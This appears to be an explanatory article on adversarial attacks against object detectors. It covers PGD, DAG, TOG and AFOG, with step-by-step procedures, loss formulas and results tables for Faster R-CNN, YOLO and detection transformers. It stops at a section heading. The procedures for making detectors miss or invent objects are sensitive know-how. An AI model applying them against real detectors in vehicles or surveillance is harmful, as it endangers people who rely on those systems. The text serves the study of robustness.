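# Imperceptible perturbations against object detectors, compared with adversarial patches and physical camouflage

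## What an object detector does and what it means to attack one

Object detection is the task of finding every object of certain kinds in an image, such as people, cars or traffic signs, and marking where each one is. Autonomous vehicles, surveillance systems and robots depend on it. An adversarial attack on a detector is a change to its input, computed to cause errors. Some attackers print a conspicuous pattern and put it in front of the camera. Others alter the image file itself, with changes meant to be too small for a person to notice. Researchers call such an alteration an imperceptible perturbation, though some are easier to see than others.

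Much of the early research on adversarial attacks concerned image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture. A detector makes many predictions per picture. The belief that detectors are hard to fool with tiny changes recurs in the literature, as does the belief that newer detectors built on transformers, a network design from language processing, resist such attacks. Judging either belief requires some knowledge of how a detector makes its predictions.

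### From pixels to boxes

An object detector receives an image as a grid of numbers. Each pixel in a colour image has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, so an image 640 pixels wide and 480 high contains 921,600 values. The detector outputs a list. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes each entry as four numbers for a rectangle (the bounding box) plus a class such as "car". Many detectors also output a confidence score for each class and an objectness score, which estimates whether the box contains any object.

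The network usually produces far more candidate boxes than there are objects, and two steps remove the excess. A confidence threshold removes every candidate with a low score. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) used a threshold of 0.6 for its example pictures. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes duplicates. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the next highest-scoring box that remains until every box has been kept or deleted.

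The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. It ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Sliding one of two identical boxes sideways by a third of its width lowers the IoU from 1 to 0.5.

Both steps matter to an attacker. With a threshold of 0.6, lowering a box's score from 0.65 to 0.55 is enough to remove it from the output. But to hide a car, the attacker has to suppress every candidate box that covers it. If only the best box is suppressed, NMS no longer deletes its neighbours, and the next best one takes its place. This is one reason to expect detectors to be harder to attack than classifiers.

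### Two-stage, one-stage and transformer detectors

Faster R-CNN is the standard example of a two-stage detector. A convolutional neural network (CNN), which passes small learned filters over the image, first turns the pixels into a coarser map of features. A small network then slides over this map. At each position, it estimates whether each of nine reference boxes, called anchors, contains an object and how to adjust the box to fit. The anchors come in three sizes and three shapes, and an image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has roughly 20,000 of them. Ren and colleagues applied NMS at an IoU of 0.7, which left about 2,000 proposals. In most of their tests, they passed the 300 highest-scoring proposals to the second stage, which assigns a class to each proposal and refines its box.

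One-stage detectors skip the proposals. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first version of YOLO, which divides the image into a 7 by 7 grid. Each cell predicts two boxes and one set of class probabilities, for 98 boxes per image. A box's score for a class is the class probability times the box's confidence, which is trained to estimate the chance of an object multiplied by the expected IoU with the true box. This version ran at 45 frames per second, and because the grid already spreads the boxes out, NMS added only 2 to 3 points of accuracy. Later versions have many more candidates. Nguyen and colleagues cite experiments in which two-stage detectors were harder to attack than one-stage ones. They explain this partly by the fact that each feature in Faster R-CNN draws on a smaller area of the image than in YOLOv4, so a local disturbance reaches fewer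 features.

Detection transformers learn during training to avoid duplicate boxes. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) presented the first one, DETR. A CNN again produces a feature map, and an encoder updates every position on the map with information from all the others through self-attention. A decoder then turns each of 100 learned vectors, called object queries, into either a box with a class or the label "no object". During training, an algorithm pairs each true object with exactly one query, and the loss penalises any other query that predicts the same object. DETR therefore needs no NMS. When Carion and colleagues added NMS as a check, it improved accuracy after the first decoder layer, where the queries have not yet exchanged information, and slightly lowered it after the last.

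*DINO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) is a stronger descendant of DETR. It gives each query an explicit box (centre, width and height) that successive decoder layers refine. It also uses deformable attention, so each query draws on a few sampled points near its box instead of the whole feature map. To discourage duplicate detections, the decoder also receives distorted copies of the true boxes during training. The network must restore the slightly distorted copies and label the more distorted ones "no object".

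The categories "CNN" and "transformer" overlap. DETR has 41.3 million parameters, 23.5 million of them in its convolutional front end, and DINO comes with either a convolutional or a transformer front end. An attack that disturbs convolutional features might therefore also work on a detection transformer, depending on which version the researchers tested. The use of NMS no longer reliably separates the two categories either. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, note that most CNN detectors still depend on NMS, but their own model can run with or without it. By default it outputs at most 300 detections without NMS, and an alternative output layer produces 8,400 candidates for NMS to filter.

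### Measuring accuracy

Researchers usually report the damage from an attack as a fall in average precision (AP). A detection counts as correct if its class is right and its IoU with a true box reaches a chosen level. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. AP summarises this trade-off for one class as the area under the precision-recall curve, and mAP is the mean AP over all classes.

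AP depends only on the order of the detection scores, so an attack that halved every score in a test set would leave AP unchanged. A deployed system with a fixed score threshold, however, might then miss most objects. A small fall in mAP is therefore weak evidence that a deployed system would be safe.

The choice of IoU level causes more confusion. The older PASCAL VOC benchmark, with 20 classes, requires an IoU of 0.5, and the resulting score is often called AP50. The usual benchmark now is COCO, for which Lin, Maire and colleagues collected 328,000 images with 2.5 million labelled objects (*Microsoft COCO*, 2014). Its standard score averages over ten IoU levels, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The box that is off by a third of its width passes only the first of these levels.

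The gap between the two measures is large. On COCO, the best Faster R-CNN that Ren and colleagues trained on a standard 16-layer network scored 42.7 at an IoU of 0.5 and 21.9 on the average, while DETR scored 62.4 and 42.0. DETR scores nearly twice as high on the averaged measure (though the test images differed somewhat), but the two detectors would look about equal if someone compared Faster R-CNN's 42.7 with DETR's 42.0. Papers also use the term mAP differently. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the class average at 0.5, whereas Nguyen and colleagues reserve it for an average over IoU levels. A sentence such as "the attack cut mAP to 10" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure it refers to.

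### The attack as an optimisation problem

Training a detector means lowering its loss, a number that measures how wrong its output is. For most detectors the loss is a weighted sum of three parts: errors of class, errors of box position and size, and errors of objectness. Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the network's parameters. An attack does the reverse, holding the parameters fixed and adjusting the image so that the loss rises. In the notation of Winter and colleagues, the attacker solves

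max over δ of L(x + δ, θ, y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the image, y the true boxes and classes, θ the parameters, L the loss and δ the perturbation. The budget ε is the most that any single pixel value may change.

The usual way to solve this is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard for classifiers, and it carries over to detectors once the attacker puts a detector's loss in place of a classifier's. It runs as follows:

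1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value. Its sign gives the direction in which a small change to that value would raise the loss.
3. Move every value by a small fixed step α in that direction.
4. Clip the result. Any value that has moved more than ε from the original goes back to the edge of the budget, and all values stay between 0 and 255.
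5. Repeat from step 2, often ten times or more.

In one line, with Π for the clipping, this is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Despite the word "descent", the attacker climbs: the method descends on the negative of the loss.

Suppose the budget is 8/255, written as a fraction because software often scales pixel values to between 0 and 1. On the original scale of 0 to 255, each pixel value can change by at most 8 levels, so a value of 120 must stay between 112 and 128. If each step is 2 levels and the gradient stays positive, four steps raise the value to 122, 124, 126 and then 128. A fifth step would raise it to 130, and clipping returns it to 128.

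Changes of 8 levels can matter, even though ordinary camera noise can be just as large, because their effects add up. For small changes, the rise in the loss is roughly the sum, over all 921,600 values, of each value's change multiplied by its gradient. Moving each value in the direction of its gradient's sign makes every term in that sum positive, while with random noise most terms cancel. If the gradients are all of similar size, the computed change raises the loss about 960 times as much (the square root of 921,600) as typical random noise that also moves every value by 8. The approximation becomes less accurate as the changes grow, so PGD takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each.

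An older method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε. It needs little computation, but according to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), later work found that it understates how vulnerable a network is. It is harder to say how much PGD might miss. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. However, their networks classified handwritten digits and small photographs. A detector's final output also depends on a threshold and often on NMS, neither of which appears in the training loss, so the perturbation with the highest loss may not cause the most missed objects. PGD is still the standard test, as *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) confirms.

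### How large is a small change?

The budget above limits the perturbation's L∞ size, which is the largest change to any pixel value. Two other common measures are L2, the square root of the sum of all squared changes, and L0, the number of pixels changed. Papers also report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares the largest possible pixel value with the mean squared change, in decibels. A higher PSNR means a fainter perturbation.

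If every value in the 640 by 480 image changes by 8, the L2 size is 8 × √921,600 = 7,680. The mean squared change is 64, so the PSNR is 10 × log₁₀(255² / 64), or about 30 dB. Turning a black square of 17 by 17 pixels white is a very different change, but it gives almost the same result on two of the four measures, L2 size and PSNR.

| Change to a 640 × 480 colour image | L∞ | L2 | L0 (pixels) | PSNR |
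|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8 | 8 | 7,680 | 307,200 | 30.1 dB |
| A 17 × 17 square goes from black to white | 255 | 7,508 | 289 | 30.3 dB |

L2 and PSNR barely distinguish a faint change across the whole image from an obvious one in a single spot. L∞ and L0 distinguish the two clearly but rank them in opposite orders. None of the four measures accounts for what the image shows, even though noise of eight intensity levels is easy to see on a clear sky and invisible in foliage.

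Two further measures are designed to match human judgement more closely. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and local structure, and gives 1 for identical images. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) runs both images through a network trained to classify pictures and measures the distance between the network's internal activations, so 0 means identical and higher means more different. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018), which introduced LPIPS, includes a large set of human similarity judgements. Distances of this kind agreed with those judgements far better than PSNR or SSIM did, but that doesn't establish how well they predict whether a person will notice an attack.

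Two papers that report ε = 10 may have allowed quite different perturbations. Winter and colleagues found that ε limits the total change in one attack but only the change per step in another. A third attack, run with ε = 5, produced changes of up to 7.

### What the attacker knows and wants

PGD uses gradients, and computing them requires the network's parameters. In a white-box attack, the attacker has these parameters and the rest of the detector's internals. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit images and see the boxes and scores the detector returns. Grey-box attacks fall between the two. For example, the attacker may know the network's design but not its parameters, or may be able to read the value of its loss.

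An attacker who lacks the target's gradients can run PGD on a surrogate, a different detector whose gradients are available, and hope that the resulting perturbation also works on the target. An attack is said to transfer when it succeeds on a detector other than the one used to build it. Some attackers maximise a weighted sum of the losses of several surrogates, on the theory that a perturbation that fools many detectors is more likely to fool an unknown one. Most perturbations are computed for a single image. A universal perturbation is one fixed δ for every image, so the attacker doesn't have to compute a new one each time, but it usually does less damage.

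Attackers also differ in the errors they want, and each aim needs its own loss. In a vanishing attack, which makes the detector miss objects, the attacker lowers the objectness scores of the candidate boxes or, in a detection transformer, pushes the queries towards "no object". In a fabrication attack, which makes the detector report objects that do not exist, the attacker raises those scores. In a mislabelling attack, the attacker changes the class but keeps the box, and can target a particular wrong class by minimising the loss as if that class were the true one. An attacker with no preference maximises the training loss and accepts whatever mixture of errors results. Rarer aims include shifting boxes off their objects and flooding NMS with so many false candidates that the detector slows down.

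Attacks on detectors fall into three broad families, according to where the attacker makes the change and whether people are meant to see it. An imperceptible perturbation alters pixel values in the image file, usually across the whole picture, in a way people are not meant to notice. The attacker needs access to the image after the camera has taken it. An adversarial patch is a pattern confined to one region, which an attacker can paste into the file or print and place in the scene. It is normally easy to see, because a faint pattern would rarely survive being printed and photographed. Adversarial camouflage covers a whole object, for example as a car's paintwork or a person's clothes. It is also visible, but an observer may mistake it for an ordinary design. These families overlap. Winter and colleagues list patches designed to be imperceptible, and an attack on the image file that changes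 only a few pixels along an object's outline.

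## The first gradient attacks on detectors: DAG and TOG

By 2017, researchers could reliably fool image classifiers with changes too faint to see. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) did the same to a detector with Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), an attack they described in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*. As far as they knew, nobody had studied the problem systematically on a large dataset before. In 2020, a group at Georgia Tech followed with TOG (targeted adversarial objectness gradient attacks), which lets the attacker choose what kind of error the detector makes. Both papers are now dated, since the detectors they attacked are from 2015 to 2018, but TOG is still used as a baseline, including in a 2026 study of vehicles that compares it with camouflage.

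### Why a detector is the harder target

A classifier makes one decision per image, whereas a detector scores many candidate boxes. A 640 by 480 image contains about 24 billion possible rectangles with edges on the pixel grid. Detectors score far fewer, but an attacker who wants to hide an object still has to suppress every candidate box that covers it.

Xie and colleagues found that perturbing an image also changes the boxes that a two-stage detector's proposal network produces. The second stage may still classify the new boxes correctly, so an attack can fail even if it makes the detector misclassify every original proposal.

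Overlapping boxes also help the attacker. The same network predicts them from nearly the same pixels, so a change that harms one box tends to harm its neighbours. A detector must also get an object's existence, position and class right, and an attack can succeed by causing an error in any of the three. *TOG* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a larger attack surface than a classifier's.

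### How small changes add up to a missed box

A rough calculation shows how a change of 8 levels can hide a box. Many detectors compute a raw score s for each box and convert it to a confidence between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). A confidence of 0.9 corresponds to a raw score of 2.20 and a confidence of 0.5 to a raw score of 0, so the attacker has to lower the raw score by 2.20 to bring the confidence from 0.9 down to 0.5.

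Suppose that the raw score responds linearly to the pixels, and that changing one pixel value by one level shifts it by 0.0000003 on average, up or down. (The figure is invented for the example.) Moving a single value by 8 levels then changes the score by about two millionths. But the image has 921,600 values, and the gradient gives the harmful direction for each one. If all of them move 8 levels in that direction, the score falls by

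921,600 × 8 × 0.0000003 ≈ 2.21

which brings the confidence to 0.5. With similar sensitivities throughout, random changes of the same size would mostly cancel and typically move the score by only about 0.002.

Suppose that 100 boxes cover the same car, all with the same confidence and the same average sensitivity. If their gradients all have the same sign at each pixel value, one perturbation brings all 100 to 0.5. If the gradients are unrelated, the attacker's best option is to move each value in the direction that lowers the score of most boxes. Each box's score then falls only about 8% as far (√(2 / 100π)), which leaves its confidence at 0.88. So the number of boxes matters less than how similar their gradients are. Gradients for boxes on the same object are probably quite similar, because otherwise DAG could not work as well as it does.

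The linear approximation treats the gradient as constant, but the gradient changes with the image, so PGD recomputes it after each small step. Pixel values already at 0 or 255 can change in only one direction. A confidence of 0.5 hides the car only if the detector's threshold is higher, and the calculation does not account for new candidates that the altered image produces.

### DAG, step by step

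Xie and colleagues built DAG for Faster R-CNN. For each image, the attack runs as follows:

1. Choose the candidates. Run the proposal network on the clean image, but raise the NMS threshold from an IoU of 0.7 to 0.9, so that NMS deletes only near-duplicates. This increases the average number of proposals from around 300 to around 3,000. Keep those that overlap a true object with an IoU above 0.1 and score above 0.1 for that object's class.
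2. Assign wrong labels. Shuffle the list of classes at random so that no class stays in its place, and give each proposal the class that has replaced its own. All the "dog" boxes in an image then get the same wrong label, for instance "train".
3. Add up the loss. For every proposal that the detector still classifies correctly, take the raw score of the true class minus the raw score of the wrong one, and sum these differences.
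4. Update the image. Compute the gradient of the sum, scale it so that its largest entry is half a brightness level, and move the image in the direction that lowers the sum.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the detector classifies none of the proposals correctly, or until 150 rounds have passed.

With tₙ for the nth proposal, lₙ for its true class, l′ₙ for its wrong class and f for the raw score, the loss in step 3 is

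L(x) = Σₙ [ f(x, tₙ, lₙ) − f(x, tₙ, l′ₙ) ]

Step 1 deals with the moving candidates by covering 3,000 proposals, so that most places where a new box might appear are only a few pixels from one already attacked. The error usually carries over to the new box. The attack did grow stronger as Xie and colleagues loosened the NMS threshold. Step 3 saves effort by dropping a proposal from the sum as soon as the detector misclassifies it.

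DAG has no budget ε, so 150 rounds of half a level each could move a pixel value by 75 levels. The attack needed an average of only 47 rounds on one network and 41 on another, and it finished on more than 99% of images. The perturbations were very faint, with a root-mean-square change per pixel of 0.4 to 0.7 levels. Ordinary image files store whole levels, so an attacker who saved the altered picture might lose much of the perturbation to rounding.

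Xie and colleagues tested four versions of Faster R-CNN on the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC 2007. Two used ZFNet, an early CNN, as the backbone (the part of a detector that extracts features), and two used the deeper VGG-16. As a control, they shuffled the rows and columns of each finished perturbation, which keeps the size of the changes but destroys their pattern.

| Backbone and training data | Clean mAP (%) | After DAG | After shuffled DAG |
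|---|---|---|---|
| ZFNet, VOC 2007 | 58.70 | 3.61 | 58.33 |
| ZFNet, VOC 2007 and 2012 | 61.07 | 1.95 | 60.94 |
| VGG-16, VOC 2007 | 69.14 | 5.92 | 68.68 |
| VGG-16, VOC 2007 and 2012 | 72.07 | 3.36 | 71.97 |

In the control, noise of exactly the same size had almost no effect, so the damage comes from the perturbation's pattern. With both backbones, the version trained on more images was more accurate on clean images but less accurate under attack.

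The perturbations worked much less well on detectors they were not built for. Those built on the ZFNet version trained on 2007 data cut the other ZFNet version's mAP from 61.07 to 22.15, but cut that of the VGG-16 version trained on the same 2007 data only from 69.14 to 66.01. Adding two perturbations together improved transfer. On R-FCN, another two-stage detector, with a 101-layer backbone, the best single perturbation lowered mAP from 78.06 to 72.78, while the sum of a ZFNet and a VGG-16 perturbation lowered it to 67.25. Xie and colleagues thought this partial transfer hinted that different networks share some basic property, such as behaving almost linearly for small changes.

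### TOG: changing the loss to choose the error

DAG attacks only the class scores and needs a proposal network, so it can't run directly on one-stage detectors such as YOLO. It also gives the attacker little control over what the detector reports in place of the correct result. Chow and colleagues designed an attack that uses the detector's training loss and doesn't need proposals.

They explain the method with YOLOv3, whose loss has four parts. For each candidate box responsible for a true object, one part pushes the objectness score towards 1, another pulls the box towards the object's true position, and a third raises the probability of the right class. For all other boxes, the fourth part pushes objectness towards 0. In training, the true objects come from human labels. TOG replaces them with a list O* of the detections the attacker wants, and then changes the image to fit:

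xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ − α · sign(∇L(xₜ, O*)) )

This is PGD with the sign reversed, because the attacker now lowers the loss for a false answer and no longer raises it for the true one. In a second paper of the same year, Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, added an untargeted version and extended the tests to Faster R-CNN. The choice of O*, of the parts of the loss and of the sign determines the error:

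- **Vanishing.** O* is empty. With no objects in the list, three of the four parts drop out, and the remaining one pushes the objectness of every box towards 0.
- **Fabrication.** O* is again empty, but the attacker raises the objectness loss, so objectness rises all over the image.
- **Mislabelling.** O* is the detector's own output on the clean image with the classes changed. The box and objectness parts hold the boxes in place while the class part changes the labels. Chow and colleagues tried both the class the detector ranked second and the one it ranked last.
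- **Untargeted.** O* is the detector's own clean output, and the attacker raises the whole loss.

None of these needs human labels, since the detector supplies the starting list itself.

The budget was 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 levels, with ten steps of about 2 levels each. The tests covered Faster R-CNN, two versions of YOLOv3 (one with a large backbone, Darknet-53, and one with a small one, MobileNet), and two versions of SSD, another one-stage detector, with inputs of 300 and 512 pixels a side. The table gives mAP in per cent from the second paper.

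| Detector and dataset | Clean | Untargeted | Vanishing | Fabrication | Mislabelling, second-ranked class | Mislabelling, last-ranked class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 Darknet, VOC | 83.43 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 3.15 | 2.80 |
| YOLOv3 MobileNet, VOC | 71.84 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 2.67 | 1.60 |
| SSD300, VOC | 76.11 | 0.86 | 5.54 | 0.57 | 2.53 | 1.44 |
| SSD512, VOC | 79.83 | 0.74 | 6.23 | 0.50 | 2.53 | 1.20 |
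| Faster R-CNN, VOC | 67.37 | 2.64 | 0.14 | 1.24 | 2.14 | 1.44 |
| YOLOv3 Darknet, COCO | 54.16 | 3.52 | 0.41 | 1.46 | 5.43 | 0.76 |

Every attack reduces every detector's mAP to near zero. But a detector that reports nothing and one that reports hundreds of false objects both score near zero, so Chow and colleagues also counted detections to check whether each attack caused the intended error. Vanishing sharply lowered the count at every confidence threshold they tried, fabrication raised it, and mislabelling left it almost unchanged. When mislabelling targeted the last-ranked class, nearly all objects got a wrong label, but fewer than 80% got the intended one.

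Comparing the numbers takes some care because the two papers define fabrication differently. The earlier paper used the formula that the later paper calls untargeted. On SSD512, that formula reduced mAP from the same clean score to 8.34 in the earlier paper and 0.74 in the later one, so some other detail of the experiment must have changed.

Objectness seems to be the weakest point of these detectors. *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (2022) tested attacks on each part of the loss separately on two sets of traffic images, and the attack on objectness did much more damage than the attacks on box position or class. One explanation is that a box with low objectness disappears from the output however good its position and class are. The results in *TOG* and its successor can't show which part is weakest, because all their attacks reduce detection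 accuracy almost to zero.

Chow and colleagues also built a universal perturbation for vanishing attacks, using 12,800 training images. For the MobileNet version of YOLOv3, this took 8 hours, but adding the perturbation to a new image took about a thousandth of a second, compared with 0.37 seconds to compute a new vanishing attack. The universal perturbation was weaker than attacks computed for each image, lowering mAP from 83.43 to 14.16 on the Darknet version of YOLOv3 and from 79.83 to 46.17 on SSD512. These scores are white-box results by the usual definition, because building the perturbation requires the detector's gradients. Chow and colleagues call the attack black-box because applying the finished perturbation requires no access to the detector.

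### DAG and TOG on the same detector

The second TOG paper also compares four untargeted attacks on one Faster R-CNN with a clean mAP of 67.37. Besides TOG and DAG, the comparison includes RAP, which disables the proposal network, and UEA, which trains a second network to produce perturbations in one pass.

| Attack | mAP after attack (%) | Time per image (seconds) | Largest change (levels) | SSIM |
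|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOG | 2.64 | 1.68 | 8 | 0.862 |
| DAG | 3.56 | 7.99 | 6 | 0.999 |
| RAP | 4.78 | 4.04 | 21 | 0.994 |
| UEA | 18.07 | 0.17 | 87 | 0.652 |

Chow and colleagues call TOG the most powerful of the four attacks, and by mAP it is. But DAG did nearly as much damage with a far fainter perturbation. It changed about half of the pixels, whereas TOG changed nearly all of them, and the L2 size of DAG's perturbation was roughly a thirtieth of TOG's. TOG's perturbation is larger because it moves every value by a full step in each round, however small that value's gradient, while DAG moves most values by much less than its maximum of half a level. Neither paper reports a test with human viewers, and we can't tell from an SSIM of 0.862 how many people would notice TOG's noise on a clear sky.

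DAG's faintness is a disadvantage when the image is resized. Chow and colleagues computed perturbations at 600 by 600 pixels and then scaled the pictures. At 300 by 300, where the clean mAP was 65.33, TOG's perturbations reduced it to 50.15 and DAG's only to 62.89. Enlarging protected the detector less. At 800 by 800, mAP was 3.86 under TOG and 13.75 under DAG. Shrinking merges or discards neighbouring pixels, which removes the perturbation's fine detail. These figures probably overstate how well the attacks survive resizing, because the researchers chose the resizing method that best preserved the perturbations.

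TOG's transfer to other detectors was uneven. Perturbations built on SSD512 cut Faster R-CNN from 67.37 to 35.98, but those built on Faster R-CNN barely affected SSD300, which fell from 76.11 to 75.80. Both of the latter detectors use VGG-16, so a shared backbone is evidently not enough for transfer. When all four attacks were built on Faster R-CNN, UEA transferred best, which Chow and colleagues attributed to its much larger changes. The kind of error can also change when a perturbation transfers. In one example, a mislabelling perturbation built on SSD300 made SSD512 detect objects that weren't there. Winter and colleagues later reported that TOG failed even on another implementation of the same detector.

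DAG and TOG show that detectors are not hard to fool with tiny changes if the attacker has the detector's parameters. The early results suggest a much smaller threat from attackers without them.

### How later detectors fare

Detectors have become much more accurate on clean images since YOLOv3, and some of that progress might be expected to carry over to attacked images. For *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), researchers at the University of Mannheim and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics tested 61 detectors, nearly all on COCO. Their detector benchmark, DetecBench, ranges from Faster R-CNN to DINO and other recent descendants of DETR. They used three basic white-box attacks with a budget of 8/255: FGSM, PGD and the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without the random starting point. The two iterative attacks ran for 20 steps, though the damage levelled off after about ten.

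Detectors' robustness has not kept pace with their accuracy. For the iterative attacks, the paper describes the link between a detector's clean accuracy and its accuracy under attack as weak in one place and absent in another. Under FGSM, a single-step attack, the more accurate detectors mostly held up better, so anyone who tested only with FGSM might wrongly conclude that more accurate detectors are generally more robust.

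In the benchmark, detectors with a transformer backbone scored only marginally higher under attack than those with a CNN backbone. Their advantage was much clearer against ordinary corruptions such as blur, fog and sensor noise, which may partly explain the reputation of transformers for robustness. Detectors that use object queries, as DETR does, were the most accurate on clean images, but under attack they did no better than older designs, apart from a few with a large Swin transformer backbone. DINO was among the more robust detectors, but only in its large version.

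The choice of backbone could matter more than the rest of the detector's design. TOOD, a one-stage detector, was relatively robust with a Swin backbone but among the least robust detectors with ConvNeXt, a modern CNN. Greater size helped moderately against the iterative attacks but made no visible difference against FGSM.

These results may make the detectors look safer than they are. The researchers chose general-purpose attacks so they could run the same test on every design, but they acknowledge that such attacks can miss weaknesses specific to detectors. Unlike TOG's vanishing attack, none of the three attacks specifically targets objectness, and none specifically targets a transformer's attention.

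## Attacks on the attention of detection transformers, 2025 to 2026

General-purpose attacks such as PGD work the same way on a detection transformer as on any other network. Researchers designed two recent attacks specifically for detection transformers. AFOG (Attention-Focused Offensive Gradient), from the Georgia Tech group that built TOG, learns where in the image to concentrate the perturbation. In August 2026, a team led from Queensland University of Technology published an attack that disrupts the detector's attention directly. Both attacks require access to the detector's parameters, and both papers report COCO's standard mAP.

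### How attention works in DETR and DINO

DETR's encoder works on the CNN's feature map, which has one position for every 32 by 32 block of pixels. A 640 by 480 image therefore gives 20 × 15 = 300 positions, each with a vector of 256 numbers. Six encoder layers update these vectors in turn.

In each layer, the network computes a query, a key and a value vector for every position. (These queries are separate from the object queries in the decoder.) To update position t, it compares t's query with the key of every position s:

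zₜₛ = (qₜ · kₛ) / √d

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. The results are t's raw attention scores, and the full list of 300 is t's row. The softmax function turns the row into positive weights that add up to 1:

aₜₛ = exp(zₜₛ) / Σⱼ exp(zₜⱼ)

The layer then averages the value vectors of all positions using these weights and adds the result to t's own vector. It does this several times in parallel with different learned parameters, and each copy is called a "head".

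Carion and colleagues found that the encoder already seems to separate individual objects, which probably makes the decoder's task easier. For example, a position on one animal attends mainly to the rest of that animal.

Comparing every position with every other takes a lot of computation. Doubling an image's width and height gives four times as many positions and 16 times as many comparisons. DINO avoids these comparisons with deformable attention, a method from *Deformable DETR* (2020). For each position, the network predicts a few sampling points near a reference point and a raw score for each point. With four points on each of four feature maps, for example, a head reads only 16 points. A softmax again turns the scores into weights, but there are no keys to compare.

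### Earlier attacks on detection transformers

The first attacks on attention used visible patches. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, computed patches that draw the attention of all queries to a single key the attacker controls. This works only if every position can attend to the patch, which isn't the case with deformable attention. Alam, Tarchoun and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attention Deficit*, solved this with a pair of patches. One redirects attention to the other, which contains the adversarial noise. The pair reduced AP on COCO to 0%.

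Imperceptible perturbations can greatly reduce detection accuracy without targeting attention. Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, ran PGD for ten steps with a perturbation limit of 10 levels and a loss that covered only the object classes. DETR-R50, which uses a 50-layer ResNet as its CNN, fell from 42.0 AP on COCO to 9.5 or 7.0, depending on the step size. Three other versions of DETR ended between 6.0 and 9.4.

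Nazeri and colleagues also designed an attack that adds box errors and the errors of DETR's intermediate decoder layers to the loss. It reduced the four versions to 3.4 to 8.4 AP on COCO, with changes less visible than PGD's. On KITTI, a set of driving images, plain PGD did more damage. An attack built for transformers therefore has to push DETR-R50 well below about 7 AP to justify its added complexity.

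### AFOG: learning where to perturb

Yahn, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, built AFOG by adding a second learned quantity to PGD. Besides the perturbation P, the attack has a map A that strengthens or weakens P at each point of the image. It runs as follows:

1. Run the detector on the clean image and treat its confident detections as the correct answer.
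2. Start with random noise within the budget for P, and set every entry of A to 1.
3. Multiply A and P entry by entry, add the product to the image, and clip the result to the budget: x′ = Π( x + A ⊙ P ).
4. Compute a loss that combines box errors and class errors.
5. Move P by a fixed step according to the sign of its gradient, as in PGD. Move A in proportion to its own gradient, after normalising it.
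6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 ten times.

A is a set of weights on the image and, despite AFOG's name, has no direct connection to the detector's attention, so the attack also works on CNN detectors. On PASCAL VOC, AFOG reduced Faster R-CNN to 2.38 mAP and SSD300 to 0.50, slightly lower than TOG did. AFOG reduced YOLOv3 to 2.28, but TOG reduced it further.

Clipping keeps the change within the budget of 8 levels, so the map can weaken the perturbation anywhere but can strengthen it only where it is below that budget. For example, where P is 6 levels, a map value of 1.2 raises the change to 7.2 and a value of 0.5 lowers it to 3. Where P is already 8 levels, a map value of 1.2 would raise the change to 9.6, but clipping returns it to 8.

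This may be why the map adds fairly little. Yahn and colleagues compared AFOG with and without the map and found that it improved the attack by 15.1% on average. For DETR-R50, an improvement of that size would mean a final mAP of 4.1 with the map and about 4.8 without it. The finished perturbation is also not very concentrated, since it changes about 97% of the pixels, by an average of 4.4 levels.

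Yahn and colleagues tested AFOG on twelve detectors and cut their clean scores of 42.1 to 62.9 mAP to between 3.8 and 25.6. The two most resistant were DETA, a detection transformer that brings back NMS (from 62.9 to 25.6), and AlignDETR (from 51.4 to 18.1). A vanishing variant, AFOG-V, changes the loss to aim for an empty list of objects, as TOG does. It cut DETA to 3.7 and AlignDETR to 1.6, did more damage than the standard version on eleven of the twelve detectors, and left none above 5.1.

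The perturbations are about as visible as TOG's, with an average SSIM between 0.81 and 0.87. Yahn and colleagues call them imperceptible but report no test with human viewers. Attacking one image took 1.45 seconds on DETR-R50 and 54 seconds on the largest detector, which has over a billion parameters.

Yahn and colleagues also examined how AFOG affected DETR's attention. In a photograph of an elephant, a position on the animal at first attended to the rest of it, but by the eighth round of the attack that link had disappeared. In two failed attacks, the link survived and so did the detections. Yahn and colleagues call the disappearance "catastrophic forgetting", but the detector's parameters never change, so it will detect the elephant normally in the next clean image. AFOG's loss function has no attention term, so the collapse was a side effect.

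### Corrupting attention directly

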